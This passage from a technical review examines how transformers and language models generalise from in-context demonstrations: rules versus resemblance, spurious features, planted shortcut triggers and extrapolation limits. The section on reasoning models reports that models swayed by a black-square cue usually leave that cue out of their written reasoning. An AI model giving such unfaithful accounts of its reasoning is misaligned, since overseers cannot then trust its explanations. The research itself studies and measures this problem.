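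BW appeared twice as often as the other inputs, to keep the labels balanced. A learner that added up similarity over every demonstration would have favoured BW's label by nearly two to one. But the split was even, and the pattern was the same when BW was not repeated. The models seem to have compared the query with each kind of input, regardless of how often it appeared.

Chan and colleagues say that this training favours neither kind of generalisation, since both solve the training problems, but that is slightly overstated. A model that matched the query on all its features and copied the label would always be right in training, while a model that relied on one fixed feature would fail whenever two of the three kinds shared that feature. Training also never included a query with a new combination of features, so the even split shows what the network does when training leaves the answer for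 BX open.

The preference reversed when the training data determined how to generalise. The researchers trained another transformer on partial-exposure sequences in which BX always had the same label as BW, with new inputs and labels in each sequence. This transformer generalised by rule on new sequences.

They next gave the test to pretrained language models, with colours and shapes as the features and nonsense words as labels. The query was a blue triangle:

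| Condition | Red triangle | Blue square | Red square | Answer by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour predicts the label | hib | fep | hib | fep |
| Shape predicts the label | hib | fep | fep | hib |
| Control | hib | fep | not shown | Either |

In the control, a model with 70 billion parameters tended to classify by colour. Adding the red square made it use colour more often when colour predicted the label, and shape more often when shape did. A fixed bias towards colour can't fully explain these changes from the control, so the model was partly rule-based. A 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and in a 1-billion-parameter model the red square made almost no difference.

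Label frequency may explain part of the size trend. In the example prompts, each demonstration appears six times, so one label appears twelve times and the other six. The rule-based answer is always the rarer label, so a model biased towards the more frequent label would seem less rule-based than it is. This would contribute to the trend if small models have more of this bias. Extra repeats of the blue square in the first condition and the red triangle in the second would have removed the problem.

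Chan and colleagues suggest that models learn to generalise by rule from language, because so much of it has a sparse, combinatorial structure. In English, for example, whether a present-tense verb takes an "s" depends only on the person and number of its subject. They also suggest that only larger models seem to pick this structure up. Making the small transformers larger had no such effect, which fits the idea that the training data matter too. The transformer trained on rules shows that a model could learn to generalise this way from its training data, but the researchers didn't vary any language model's training text.

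### Copying the closest example or combining two definitions

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test with the same layout, with three combinations shown and the fourth missing. (This is a different team from the one that studied lexical task heads.) The inputs are made-up words in an invented language. One prompt gives the ending "-or" for *big*, "-um" for *one* and "-nak" for *many*, each on a separate word. It also shows that a big single *zud* is "zud-or-um". The query is for many big *wugs*, a combination the prompt never shows. Combining the two definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

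Unlike the partial-exposure test, this one has a right answer, because the separate definitions fix it. A model that copies may prefer resemblance or may be unable to combine. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers in 17 models. The table gives the copied answer's share of their combined probability, from the smallest model in each family to the largest:

| Family | Parameters | Share for the copied answer |
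|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 0.91, 0.75, 0.73, 0.83, 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 0.86, 0.49, 0.10, 0.02 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 0.50, 0.09, 0.01, 0.00 |
| OLMo-2 | 1B, 7B, 13B | 0.58, 0.21, 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.09 |

Yang, Guo and colleagues say that size does not explain the difference between models, since Pythia-12B copies and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combines. That holds across families, but within the Qwen and OLMo families larger models copy much less, which agrees with Chan and colleagues. The Pythia models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, far fewer than the newer families, so their training may have ended too early to move them beyond copying.

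Evidence from checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training, fits this. At each checkpoint, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt and measured how much the balance between the two answers shifted. In OLMo-2-7B, the ending in the closest example at first mattered more than the word in the query that signals *many*. This reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens. The model did not beat chance at choosing among four possible forms until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it did not write the right form unaided with any regularity until about 3.6 trillion. For a long stretch, then, its answers depended mainly on the query but were still mostly wrong, so an experimenter who looked only at the answers would have concluded that it was copying throughout.

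The timing depends heavily on the prompt format. When the prompt used short codes instead of word endings, the same model rose above chance at around 143 billion tokens. The order also varies between runs, and in an older OLMo model the balance between the two influences changed direction repeatedly.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also changed the training data, which Chan and colleagues could not do for language models. They continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B with 3% of the text replaced by synthetic documents that define endings and then use them in answers. Within 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share fell from 0.82 to almost zero. Natural passages that define a term and use it later had no such effect. In a smaller model, synthetic documents worked equally well when every combination needed for their answers had already appeared on another word, so the model didn't need practice with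 missing combinations.

A third kind of training used exercises rewritten from real documents, each with a question that could be answered only by using a definition in the exercise. It made the model better at following made-up labels, by 17.6 percentage points on one dataset of questions sorted by type, but did not change how the model copied endings.

This result supports the claim that training data can make in-context learning more rule-like. It fits less well with the idea that rule-like structure in text is enough to have this effect. The models became more rule-like when predicting the next token required applying definitions, and the benefit was mostly limited to problems similar to those in training. Ordinary pretraining could still produce a broad preference for rules if it includes enough varied practice in applying them, but this result doesn't show that it does.

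### Preferences that come and go during pretraining

A preference for one hypothesis can also disappear and return within a single training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic problems whose answers counted upwards (8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3, and so on). The correct answer to the query 68 − 60 is 8, but a model that continues the count gives the next number in the sequence instead. OLMo3-32B gave the arithmetic answer 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

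Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and found it in several other tests. They checked the obvious alternative explanations:

- Accuracy on common benchmarks stayed stable across the same checkpoints, so the models had not become worse in general.
- The jumps also appeared in the probabilities of the two answers, so they don't come from counting only the likelier one.
- A single further training step barely changed the answers, even with a large step size.
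- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps but did not remove them.

They explain this by suggesting that different mechanisms compete for space in a network of limited size, and that the most recent training data determines which one prevails. They support this with an experiment they call preliminary, in which they continued pretraining on data chosen to favour either the count or the arithmetic. The model kept to the intended behaviour in both cases. Here too, the larger model did the task more often than the 7-billion-parameter model, which continued the surface pattern on many of the tests.

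The two modes are not equivalent to resemblance and rules, because "give the next number" is itself a rule, even though it ignores the input. In another test, every demonstration has the answer 83, and the constant function is the simplest hypothesis that fits. Wen and colleagues call a model that answers 83 a "parrot", but anyone strictly applying Occam's razor would give the same answer. The experiments show that a model's preference between two fitting hypotheses can be unstable, whichever one counts as parroting.

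This weakens any conclusion drawn from one checkpoint per model, including the size trend that Chan and colleagues found in three language models. Identifying a checkpoint's mode would not correct the problem, because it may do the task on one dataset and not on another. When the researchers swapped the labels of positive and negative reviews, results on two sentiment datasets had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints.

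### The prompt and fine-tuning on the same data

Chan and colleagues tested only how language models generalise from information in the prompt, because testing how they generalise from information in their weights would have meant retraining them. Fine-tuning can replace retraining and takes less compute, and the same examples can serve as either demonstrations or training data.

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared the two methods mainly on Llama3-8B. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and it had one of two nonsense labels, depending on which side of a straight line through the grid of pairs it fell. Given the same examples, in-context learning and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but made different errors.

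In context, the model tended to extend a label along rows and columns of the grid. If a demonstration contained the number 30, other pairs with 30 in the same place tended to get its label. This is generalisation by resemblance, but based on sharing an exact number rather than on having close values. The model also tended to divide the grid along its diagonal, as if applying a rule about which number is larger. Fine-tuning showed weaker signs of this tendency. When the demonstrations strictly alternated between the labels, the model in context gave every query the label due next, even for inputs that the prompt had labelled otherwise.

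Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity across all 10,000 inputs. After fine-tuning, activity in the middle layers had collapsed into two groups, one for each label. When the model learned in context, activity still differed between inputs with the same label, and was noticeably similar among the inputs that had appeared as demonstrations. The fine-tuned model looks like Chan's rule-based learner because it discards details that don't matter for the label, while the in-context learner keeps the details it could use to generalise by resemblance. But the researchers note that their evidence is correlational. They didn't change the internal activity to see whether the errors changed with it.

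Other comparisons point the opposite way. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash made-up facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested whether it could infer what followed from them, such as that glons are less dangerous than femps if femps are more dangerous than glons. On one dataset of fictional celebrities, the model had to name a person from a description after seeing only statements that gave the name first. Its accuracy was almost perfect when the facts were in the prompt and close to 0% after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model always chose names that had been answers in training.

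The prompt also had the advantage for syllogisms and for new combinations of rules in an invented procedure that resembles taking derivatives. The advantage was smaller when the facts formed a larger connected body of knowledge, and it almost disappeared when the training data stated only one fact about a category. Chan also worked on this study.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used each method to teach 18 open models the grammars of formal languages from up to 1,024 example strings. They scored each model by whether it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the same grammar, but neither method had an advantage on strings from a different one. The two methods produced similar probabilities for individual strings when the models had only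 partly learned the language, but the probabilities diverged as the models improved. A plausible reason is that with few examples both methods still rely on the same pretrained model.

The newer results support part of Chan's contrast. Learning from a prompt and learning through weights leave different biases, and larger or longer-trained language models tend to be more rule-like in context. But the results don't support a general law that learning through weights favours rules while learning from a prompt favours resemblance. The LSTMs in the film-review experiment learned through their weights and were mostly exemplar-based, and Gemini drew logical conclusions better from its prompt than from fine-tuning. The studies also measure different things. None of the three comparisons with fine-tuning gave both methods the partial-exposure test, the direct way to check Chan's contrast in language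 models.

### Whether the two kinds are distinct

A learner that goes by similarity can behave like one that follows a rule if a few features count for nearly everything. Suppose that similarity starts at 1 and that a mismatch on the first feature multiplies it by s₁, and one on the second by s₂. For the query BX, the similarities are s₁ to AX, s₂ to BW and s₁s₂ to AW. If each example votes for its label in proportion to its similarity, the probability of label 0 is

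s₂ ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂)

With s₁ = s₂ = 0.1, this is 48%, close to the even split. With s₁ = 0.01 and s₂ = 0.9, the first feature dominates and this is 98%, which is hard to distinguish from the result of following a rule.

However, a learner with fixed feature weights cannot pass the whole test. If AW has label 0 instead of 1, the second feature predicts the labels, and the rule gives BX label 1. But the learner with the dominant first feature gives it label 0 with a probability of 99%. To be right both times, it has to work out from the examples which feature should dominate. The language models did some of this with colour and shape, where the two prompts differed only in the label of the red square. Whether we call the result a rule or a well-chosen similarity, we still need to explain how the model sets the weights.

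In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum derives both patterns from the averaging over hypotheses described earlier. People saw one or more examples of a hidden number concept and judged which other numbers would fit. After seeing only 16, they gave graded judgments, rating 8 likelier than 9 and 17 likelier than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted powers of two and almost nothing else. If the examples are random draws from the concept, each has a probability of 1/6 under "powers of two from 2 to 64" and 1/50 under "even numbers up to 100". One example therefore favours the first hypothesis by about 8 to 1, and four favour it by about 4,800 to 1. Averaging produces similarity-like judgments when the posterior is spread over many hypotheses and rule-like judgments when it is concentrated on one. This model fitted people's judgments better than a pure similarity or pure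 rule model, though only eight people took part.

The same reasoning could also explain the small transformers' behaviour. Repeating AX, AW and BW doesn't help a learner choose between the hypotheses "A" and "A *or* X", because both predict every label correctly. A learner that gave them equal weight would split evenly over BX however long the prompt was, without comparing BX with any example. Training on sequences where BX always has the same label as BW would then remove the second hypothesis. Chan's results fit this account as well as they fit one in which the model compares BX with the examples.

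A model's answers alone may never show whether it generalises by rule or by resemblance. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, point out that each account can imitate the other, since one can define two inputs as similar exactly when a rule treats them alike. They propose to distinguish the two processes by how the learner uses what it has stored. When the learner applies a rule, the new item must strictly meet a condition more abstract than the item itself. When it compares the item with a stored example, the two are equally detailed and may match only partly. Hahn and Chater also distinguish following a rule from behaving in a way that a rule describes, as planets move according to Newton's laws without any knowledge of them. On that view, the partial-exposure test can show only that a rule describes a model's answers.

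*Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations* (2005) draws a related distinction that one can look for inside a model. Function vectors are evidence of rule use, because they work even on a prompt without demonstrations, where the model has no examples to compare with the query. The Pythia models show something closer to similarity, since hiding one ending in the closest example was enough to reverse the preferred answer in Pythia-2.8B. Marcus (2005), in *Opposites detract*, argues that a mind can use rules and similarity at the same time in the same domain. Llama3-8B seems to have done so on the grid of numbers, where it compared the two numbers in a pair and also reused the labels of numbers it had seen.

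## Spurious correlations in the demonstrations

A feature can match the labels in a prompt even though the prompt's writer intended a different one. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a test in which each demonstration presents a bet and its outcome, and the label records whether taking the bet was the right decision. Every bet with a positive expected value (the average gain) wins and every other bet loses, so "it had a positive expected value" and "it won" both fit all the labels. In the query, the outcome conflicts with the expected value, which makes models more likely to answer incorrectly.

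The outcome is a spurious feature here only because the experimenter intended a different task. It correlates perfectly with the intended feature, so the demonstrations are ambiguous, like those that Si and colleagues gave to GPT-3. If the correlation is imperfect, a few demonstrations, called minority examples, separate the two features and can be strong evidence of which one defines the task.

### When following the spurious feature is reasonable

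Suppose a prompt contains 20 bets. In 18 of them, the expected value and the outcome suggest the same label. In the other two, a good bet lost or a bad bet won, and the label follows the expected value. If each label has a probability ε of being wrong, only these two bets change the odds:

odds of expected value to outcome = prior odds × ((1 − ε) ÷ ε)²

A learner might start with equal odds, or it might favour the outcome by 10 to 1 because people so often judge decisions by their results:

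| Label noise | Evidence for expected value | Probability of the outcome rule, equal prior | Probability of the outcome rule, 10-to-1 prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 361 to 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 30% | 5.4 to 1 | 16% | 65% |

Following the outcome is an error under either prior when the noise rate is 5%. At 30%, two mislabelled bets are not unusual, so following the outcome is a reasonable inference for the learner that started at 10 to 1. For that learner, it becomes reasonable once the noise rate passes 24%.

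However, the prompt is evidence against so much noise. If 30% of labels were wrong, all 20 would match the true rule only about once in 1,250 prompts. For a learner that assigns equal prior probability to every noise rate from 0 to 100%, the labels would favour expected value by 190 to 1, enough to overturn the 10-to-1 prior.

A learner that knows the intended rule can still have good reason to use the spurious feature. The learner has to calculate the expected value, but the prompt includes the outcome. If the learner judges expected values correctly 80% of the time, the outcome matches the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the outcome is more likely to be right when the two disagree, by odds of 9 to 4. Relying on the outcome makes sense only for queries that resemble the demonstrations. On queries where winning is unrelated to the label, the outcome is right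 half the time, while the learner's judgment is still right 80% of the time.

### Training a transformer to resist a spurious feature

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried to train transformers that ignore spurious features in their prompts. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training photographs, most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have land, but in the test photographs the background is unrelated to the type of bird. A pretrained image model, DINOv2, turned each photograph into 768 numbers.

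They first built training sequences in the usual way, by sampling labeled photographs, and trained the transformer to predict each label from the examples before it. Each sequence had up to 512 demonstrations, and a tenth of the birds of each kind had the background that was unusual for that kind. They scored the model by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

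This approach has two problems. First, the rule linking photographs to labels never changes, so the transformer can store it in its weights and does not need the demonstrations. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with four demonstrations and 84.8% with 512, so it had evidently learned to ignore them. Second, every training query comes from the same photographs as the demonstrations, so the background also helps predict the query's label, and a transformer that uses it gets a lower loss.

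Harutyunyan and colleagues made one change for each problem:

- **Shuffled coordinates.** They put the 768 numbers in a new random order for every sequence, keeping the same order within it. The transformer then had to work out from the demonstrations how the numbers related to the labels.
- **Balanced queries.** After each demonstration they inserted a query from a set in which the background was unrelated to the bird, and they trained the model only on these queries. An attention mask kept the inserted queries from affecting the rest of the sequence. This requires knowing the background of every training photograph.

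On Waterbirds, the balanced queries made no real difference, because DINOv2 represents birds much better than backgrounds. A linear classifier trained on 512 photographs identified the kind of bird with 95% accuracy but the background with only 65%. The researchers therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a fixed vector to the embeddings of photographs with one background and subtracting it from those with the other. The linear classifier could then identify the background perfectly. They also tested recognition of blond hair on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which few of the blond people are men.

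The table gives worst-group accuracy with 512 demonstrations. The last three rows show conventional methods applied to the same demonstrations. Ordinary training minimises the average error, while GroupDRO minimises the error on the worst-off group and requires a group label for each demonstration.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, usual sequences | 84.8% | 82.0% | 26.2% |
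| Transformer, shuffled coordinates | 92.6% | 77.5% | 26.0% |
| Transformer, shuffled coordinates and balanced queries | 92.0% | 90.2% | 68.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.4% | 71.2% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 75.7% | 49.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.1% | 86.9% | 61.5% |

With both changes, the transformer beat ordinary training and GroupDRO on all three datasets. On a language task where words such as "never" correlated with contradictions, the three methods scored within about half a point of one another.

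On Waterbirds-severe, four demonstrations usually include no minority example, so the bird and the background predict the labels equally well. GroupDRO had a worst-group accuracy of 7.4% and the transformer trained with only shuffled coordinates had 10.9%, so both nearly always followed the background in their worst group. The transformer that had also trained on balanced queries reached 61.9%. The demonstrations can't account for this difference, so the balanced queries must have given the model a prior against the background.

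That prior was quite specific. Harutyunyan and colleagues took the transformer trained on the original Waterbirds with both changes and gave it demonstrations labelled by background. Its accuracy was only 54.4%, and rose only to 58.5% when the demonstrations were balanced so that the kind of bird no longer predicted the label. On Waterbirds-severe, it got every majority example right and every minority example wrong. Yet it distinguished pairs of bird species in another dataset with 99.7% accuracy when no spurious feature was present. The researchers suspect that it had learned to ignore the Waterbirds background in particular.

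To get a more general learner, they trained on many tasks with different spurious features. In each sequence, the transformer had to tell apart two of 191 categories of plants and animals from the iNaturalist dataset. To create a spurious feature, they picked up to 199 of the 768 numbers at random and replaced them with values from the other category in a tenth of the examples. The best version also received the group of each demonstration, and a quarter of its training queries repeated an earlier demonstration, which encourages the model to look back for matching examples.

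This transformer got 99.1% of minority examples right on categories it had never seen, but the test was not very demanding, since GroupDRO got 99.0% and ordinary training 98.4%. The transfer to Waterbirds is more impressive. With 256 demonstrations, the transformer's worst-group accuracy was 92.2%, against 89.8% for GroupDRO and 88.1% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds-severe, however, it was only 2.3%, against 78.6% for GroupDRO and 65.4% for ordinary training. The transformer stayed robust to the added background vector until that vector's length reached about 40% of the average length of the image vectors. Its robustness extended to new tasks, but only when the spurious features were about as strong as those in its training.

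### Shortcuts planted in prompts

Planting a spurious feature in a large language model's prompt is easier than retraining the model on balanced queries. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, using GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, an open model from Meta. They added a trigger to the demonstrations with one label, then to test inputs with the other label. A model that follows the trigger gets those inputs wrong. The triggers included letters, symbols, common and rare words, a neutral sentence ("This is a shortcut.") and a Shakespearean style.

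Most prompts had four demonstrations and asked about the sentiment of reviews or the offensiveness of social media posts. Averaged over the four datasets, the results for OPT were:

| Parameters | Accuracy without a trigger | Drop with a word, in points | Drop with a sentence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
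| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The trigger's meaning doesn't explain these large drops, since adding triggers to only the demonstrations or only the test inputs changed accuracy by a few points at most.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but the evidence for this is thin. With the sentence trigger, the drop in accuracy hardly depends on model size, and with the word trigger, only the largest model stands out. The smaller GPT-2 model lost little accuracy with the word trigger, but it was already at chance on sentiment. On a different task, finding the director's name in a question about a film, the smallest OPT model lost 15.6 points with the word trigger, while the largest lost only 6.6.

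The trigger also correlates perfectly with the label in these prompts, so a model that follows it is using a rule that fits the evidence. Background knowledge makes the trigger a poor choice. The labels are words like "positive" and "negative", which under a sensible prior are much more likely to depend on sentiment than on the trigger "This is a shortcut."

With eight demonstrations, a trigger in just one of them lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four. This is hard to explain as inference from the demonstrations, because one example is weaker evidence for a rule than four. Tang and colleagues take the result as a remarkable ability to spot shortcuts. Generalisation by resemblance may be a better explanation, because when only one demonstration contains the trigger, a query with the trigger resembles that demonstration much more than the others.

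### Newer models and models that reason

A model that reasons before it answers could in principle notice a shortcut and reject it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this with a cue from the study that also used the bets. The demonstrations are easy multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer. The query is a question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the square is next to an option that may be wrong. The table shows how often the square made a model switch to the marked option, among questions where it had originally chosen another:

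| Family | Reasoning model | Comparable model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini | 21.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen | 15.8% | 13.9% |

Reasoning training made no consistent difference. The highest switching rate, 43.5%, was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training. All the models worked step by step before answering. A harmless change of wording made them switch only 1% to 4% of the time, so the square had an effect.

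We can also read these rates as scores on disambiguating queries. "Choose the marked option" and "choose the correct option" fit the demonstrations equally well, yet every model chose something other than the marked option more than half the time. That suggests a fairly strong prior for answering the question, similar to GPT-3's preference for sentiment. Following the mark can also make sense, since a user who marks every correct answer may well have marked this one deliberately. One of the DeepSeek reasoning model's answers included this explanation.

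When the square changed their answer, the reasoning models described its influence in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with less than 4% for the other models. Their written reasoning still usually left out the feature that had decided the answer.

Training can reduce the effect of such cues. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT OSS 20B on questions accompanied by an argument for a wrong answer. The training rewarded each model for choosing that answer as often with the argument as without it. After training on only 64 questions, both models also became less likely, on average, to follow five other cues, including the black squares and a mislabelled demonstration. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which is very difficult. Relying on a cue is more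 reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer, so the models' use of cues here is partly defensible.

Demonstrations can also steer a reasoning model away from a misleading feature. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours correlated with grades at 0.73, while sleep and stress were much weaker predictors. Without demonstrations, several models made larger errors when they reasoned for longer, and Claude Opus 4 came to rely less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. With 8 or 16 examples of real students, its predictions depended more on study hours, however long it reasoned. The models' written reasoning suggests that they looked for the most similar students among the examples, again generalising by resemblance.

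Explaining the labels in demonstrations may also help. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave models eight demonstrations with an explanation for every possible label, including the wrong ones. They tested the models on datasets designed to defeat common shortcuts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 65.2% to 70.9% on pairs of sentences that look like paraphrases but may not be, and from 70.7% to 77.4% on one set of adversarial inference problems. On ordinary paraphrases, it fell from 83.7% to 78.9%. The shortcuts in these datasets come from common patterns in language data, so the improvement may not carry over to triggers planted in the demonstrations.

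### Text as a shortcut past the images

When demonstrations combine images and text, a model can use the text as a shortcut. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which each demonstration pairs an image with an answer and the model must infer the rule. In one task, each image shows two numbers, and the model must infer which arithmetic operation produces the answer.

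Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, was almost perfect on two such tasks when it received the demonstrations as text or first wrote out what each image contained. When it worked from the images directly, its accuracy was 78.3% with an instruction that described the task and 44.8% with a generic instruction to look at the demonstrations and answer the query. The model could read the images and infer the rule from text, so it was evidently making poor use of the images as demonstrations. The drop in accuracy alone wouldn't show this, because an instruction is also evidence about the task.

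Shabtay and colleagues attribute this to training that seldom requires such use. They built MIME, a training set of 23,578 prompts with one to five demonstrations each, on topics ranging from counting the sides of polygons to transforming grids. Every prompt has the same generic instruction and no text states the rule, so the model can find the rule only by relating the images to their answers.

Fine-tuning on MIME raised average accuracy over 11 other tasks in all three models tested:

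| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3% | 77.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 57.2% | 65.3% |
| Granite-Vision-4.1-4B | 37.7% | 55.7% |

In the control experiment, the researchers trained on the same prompts but stated the rule in the text. The gain was much smaller, and in the middle to late layers the model paid even less attention to the demonstration images than before fine-tuning. The same images and answers therefore had very different effects depending on whether the model needed them. This resembles the results with balanced queries on Waterbirds and with AmbiBench, where fine-tuning helped only if two features varied.

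Other tests confirm that the MIME-trained model relied more on its demonstrations than the original Qwen model did. With four demonstrations, shuffling the answers among the images lowered the MIME-trained model's accuracy by 52.3 points and the original model's by 30.9.

A variant of the method also hides each demonstration's answer with a probability of one half during training, so that some demonstrations can help only through their images. On five of the tasks, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 78.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 76.1%. This lead comes entirely from a task with clock faces, where the smaller model scored 70.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 36.1%. On the other four tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 86% and the smaller model 80%. The result is still a large improvement on the original Qwen model's 59.0%, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is generally better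 than Claude Opus 5 at learning from images.

### Whether a simplicity bias explains shortcuts

A common explanation for why models learn shortcuts is that shortcuts are simple. According to *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), spurious features typically use low-complexity circuits, which dominate the gradients that change a network's weights during training. No weights change when a model learns from a prompt, so for simplicity to explain shortcuts there, the model's prior would have to assign the shortcut a higher probability because it is simpler.

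The results on Waterbirds partly support this if "simple" means easy for a linear classifier to read from the input. The transformer with only shuffled coordinates did well on its worst group when the background was hard to read, but much worse when the background was easier to read than the bird. However, a feature that is easy to read also gives more reliable information about training queries from the same source, so using it could be good inference even without a preference for simplicity.

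Language models provide clearer counterexamples. GPT-3 almost always followed sentiment rather than final punctuation, even though punctuation is the simpler feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the marked option 43.5% of the time when Chua and Evans used a black square and 22.0% when they used a white one, although the two rules are equally simple by any ordinary measure. The choice of symbol also mattered in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), which marked correct answers with an asterisk because it lowered accuracy less than the other symbols tried. The models may have seen some of these symbols used as markers more often than others, and Chua and Evans note that recent training data may include the black-square test itself.

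A simplicity bias therefore predicts a shortcut only if the shortcut is the simpler hypothesis under the model's prior, which depends on training. The balanced queries reversed the transformer's preference for the background without making the background more complex. Simplicity can explain a preference only if researchers measure it separately from that preference, for example by how quickly networks learn each feature.

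## Predicting behaviour on inputs unlike the demonstrations

Researchers measure a model's preference between hypotheses partly in the hope of predicting what it will do on inputs that nobody has tested. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. On disambiguating queries, the model answers as hypothesis *h* would.
2. It does so consistently, from one prompt to the next.
3. It will therefore also follow *h* on inputs far from the demonstrations.

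A model can match a rule on every query within the range of the demonstrations and still depart from it outside that range. Suppose the demonstrations are −1 → −2, 0 → 0 and 1 → 2. Both 2x and 2x³ fit them, but for the query 0.5 they predict 1 and 0.25. The model answers 1, and it agrees with 2x on a thousand more queries between −1 and 1. These answers rule out 2x³, but not a rule that computes 2x and limits the output to between −3 and 3. That rule equals 2x everywhere between −1 and 1, but for the query 5 it gives 3, while 2x gives 10.

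Language models are often inconsistent. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 model switched from sentiment to topic after almost any hint, and OLMo3-32B switched from doing arithmetic to continuing a count and back within a few checkpoints. Even a perfectly consistent model could be following the capped rule, so consistency would not justify the prediction.

Whether the prediction holds depends on what is new about the distant input. Take a transformer trained on straight lines y = wx, with w and x between −1 and 1:

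| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The input | Demonstrations from y = 0.5x, then the query x = 20 |
| The function, from a familiar class | Demonstrations from y = 7x |
| The class | Demonstrations from y = cos x |

An input can also combine familiar features in a new way, as BX does in the partial-exposure test. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers, whose training distributions are known.

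### New inputs under a familiar function

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers on polynomials of degree 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. The models were nearly perfect within that range. As the inputs moved beyond it, the predictions levelled off at fixed limits regardless of the demonstrations, much like the capped rule. These limits are the "boundary values" that Naim, Fouilhé and Asher had found for linear functions.

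The new study proves that a common transformer design makes such a limit unavoidable. Just before the output, a normalisation layer rescales the network's internal vector to a bounded length. The number computed from that vector therefore has a maximum size, which any sloping line eventually exceeds. The proof covers models that output a single number. A language model writes numbers digit by digit, so a bound on its internal vectors doesn't limit the size of the numbers it can write.

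Narrowed attention may be a second cause of the errors, though the evidence for this is weak. When the queries came from a range nine times as wide as in training, the first layer's attention narrowed to the equivalent of about 1.8 positions in the prompt, on average. A model that attends to so little of the prompt can hardly work out a line from it. But Naim and colleagues flattened the attention, both in trained models and throughout training, and neither change fixed the problem.

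Other studies found milder effects. Garg and colleagues gave their transformer demonstrations whose inputs all came from one orthant (a region where each coordinate keeps a fixed sign), and its errors stayed close to those of least squares. The inputs were arranged differently from those in training, though their sizes were similar.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that a simplified transformer with linear attention still predicts well when the query comes from a new distribution, but not when the demonstration inputs do. The model's prediction is proportional to the query, so it cannot level off as the query grows. Larger, nonlinear transformers did better with the changed demonstrations. How far a model can extrapolate therefore depends on its architecture as well as on the hypothesis it appears to follow.

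### New functions from a familiar class

Naim and colleagues also kept the inputs between −1 and 1 and made the coefficients larger. Enough demonstrations determine the function exactly, so least squares makes no errors however large the coefficients are. The table gives the calculated errors for straight lines with random slopes and intercepts, as a share of the error from always answering 0. The kernel smoother averages the outputs of the demonstrations, giving more weight to those near the query.

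| Coefficients up to | Transformer | Kernel smoother |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 5% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 16% | 7% |
| 5 | 39% | 7% |
| 10 | 61% | 6% |

Naim and colleagues call the transformer's decline a cliff, which is a little strong, since it still accounts for about 84% of the variation with coefficients up to 3. But a procedure that fitted a line would not get worse at all, and from that point on the transformer does worse than a crude smoother. A transformer trained without the final normalisation layer declined in much the same way, so that layer isn't capping an otherwise correct answer.

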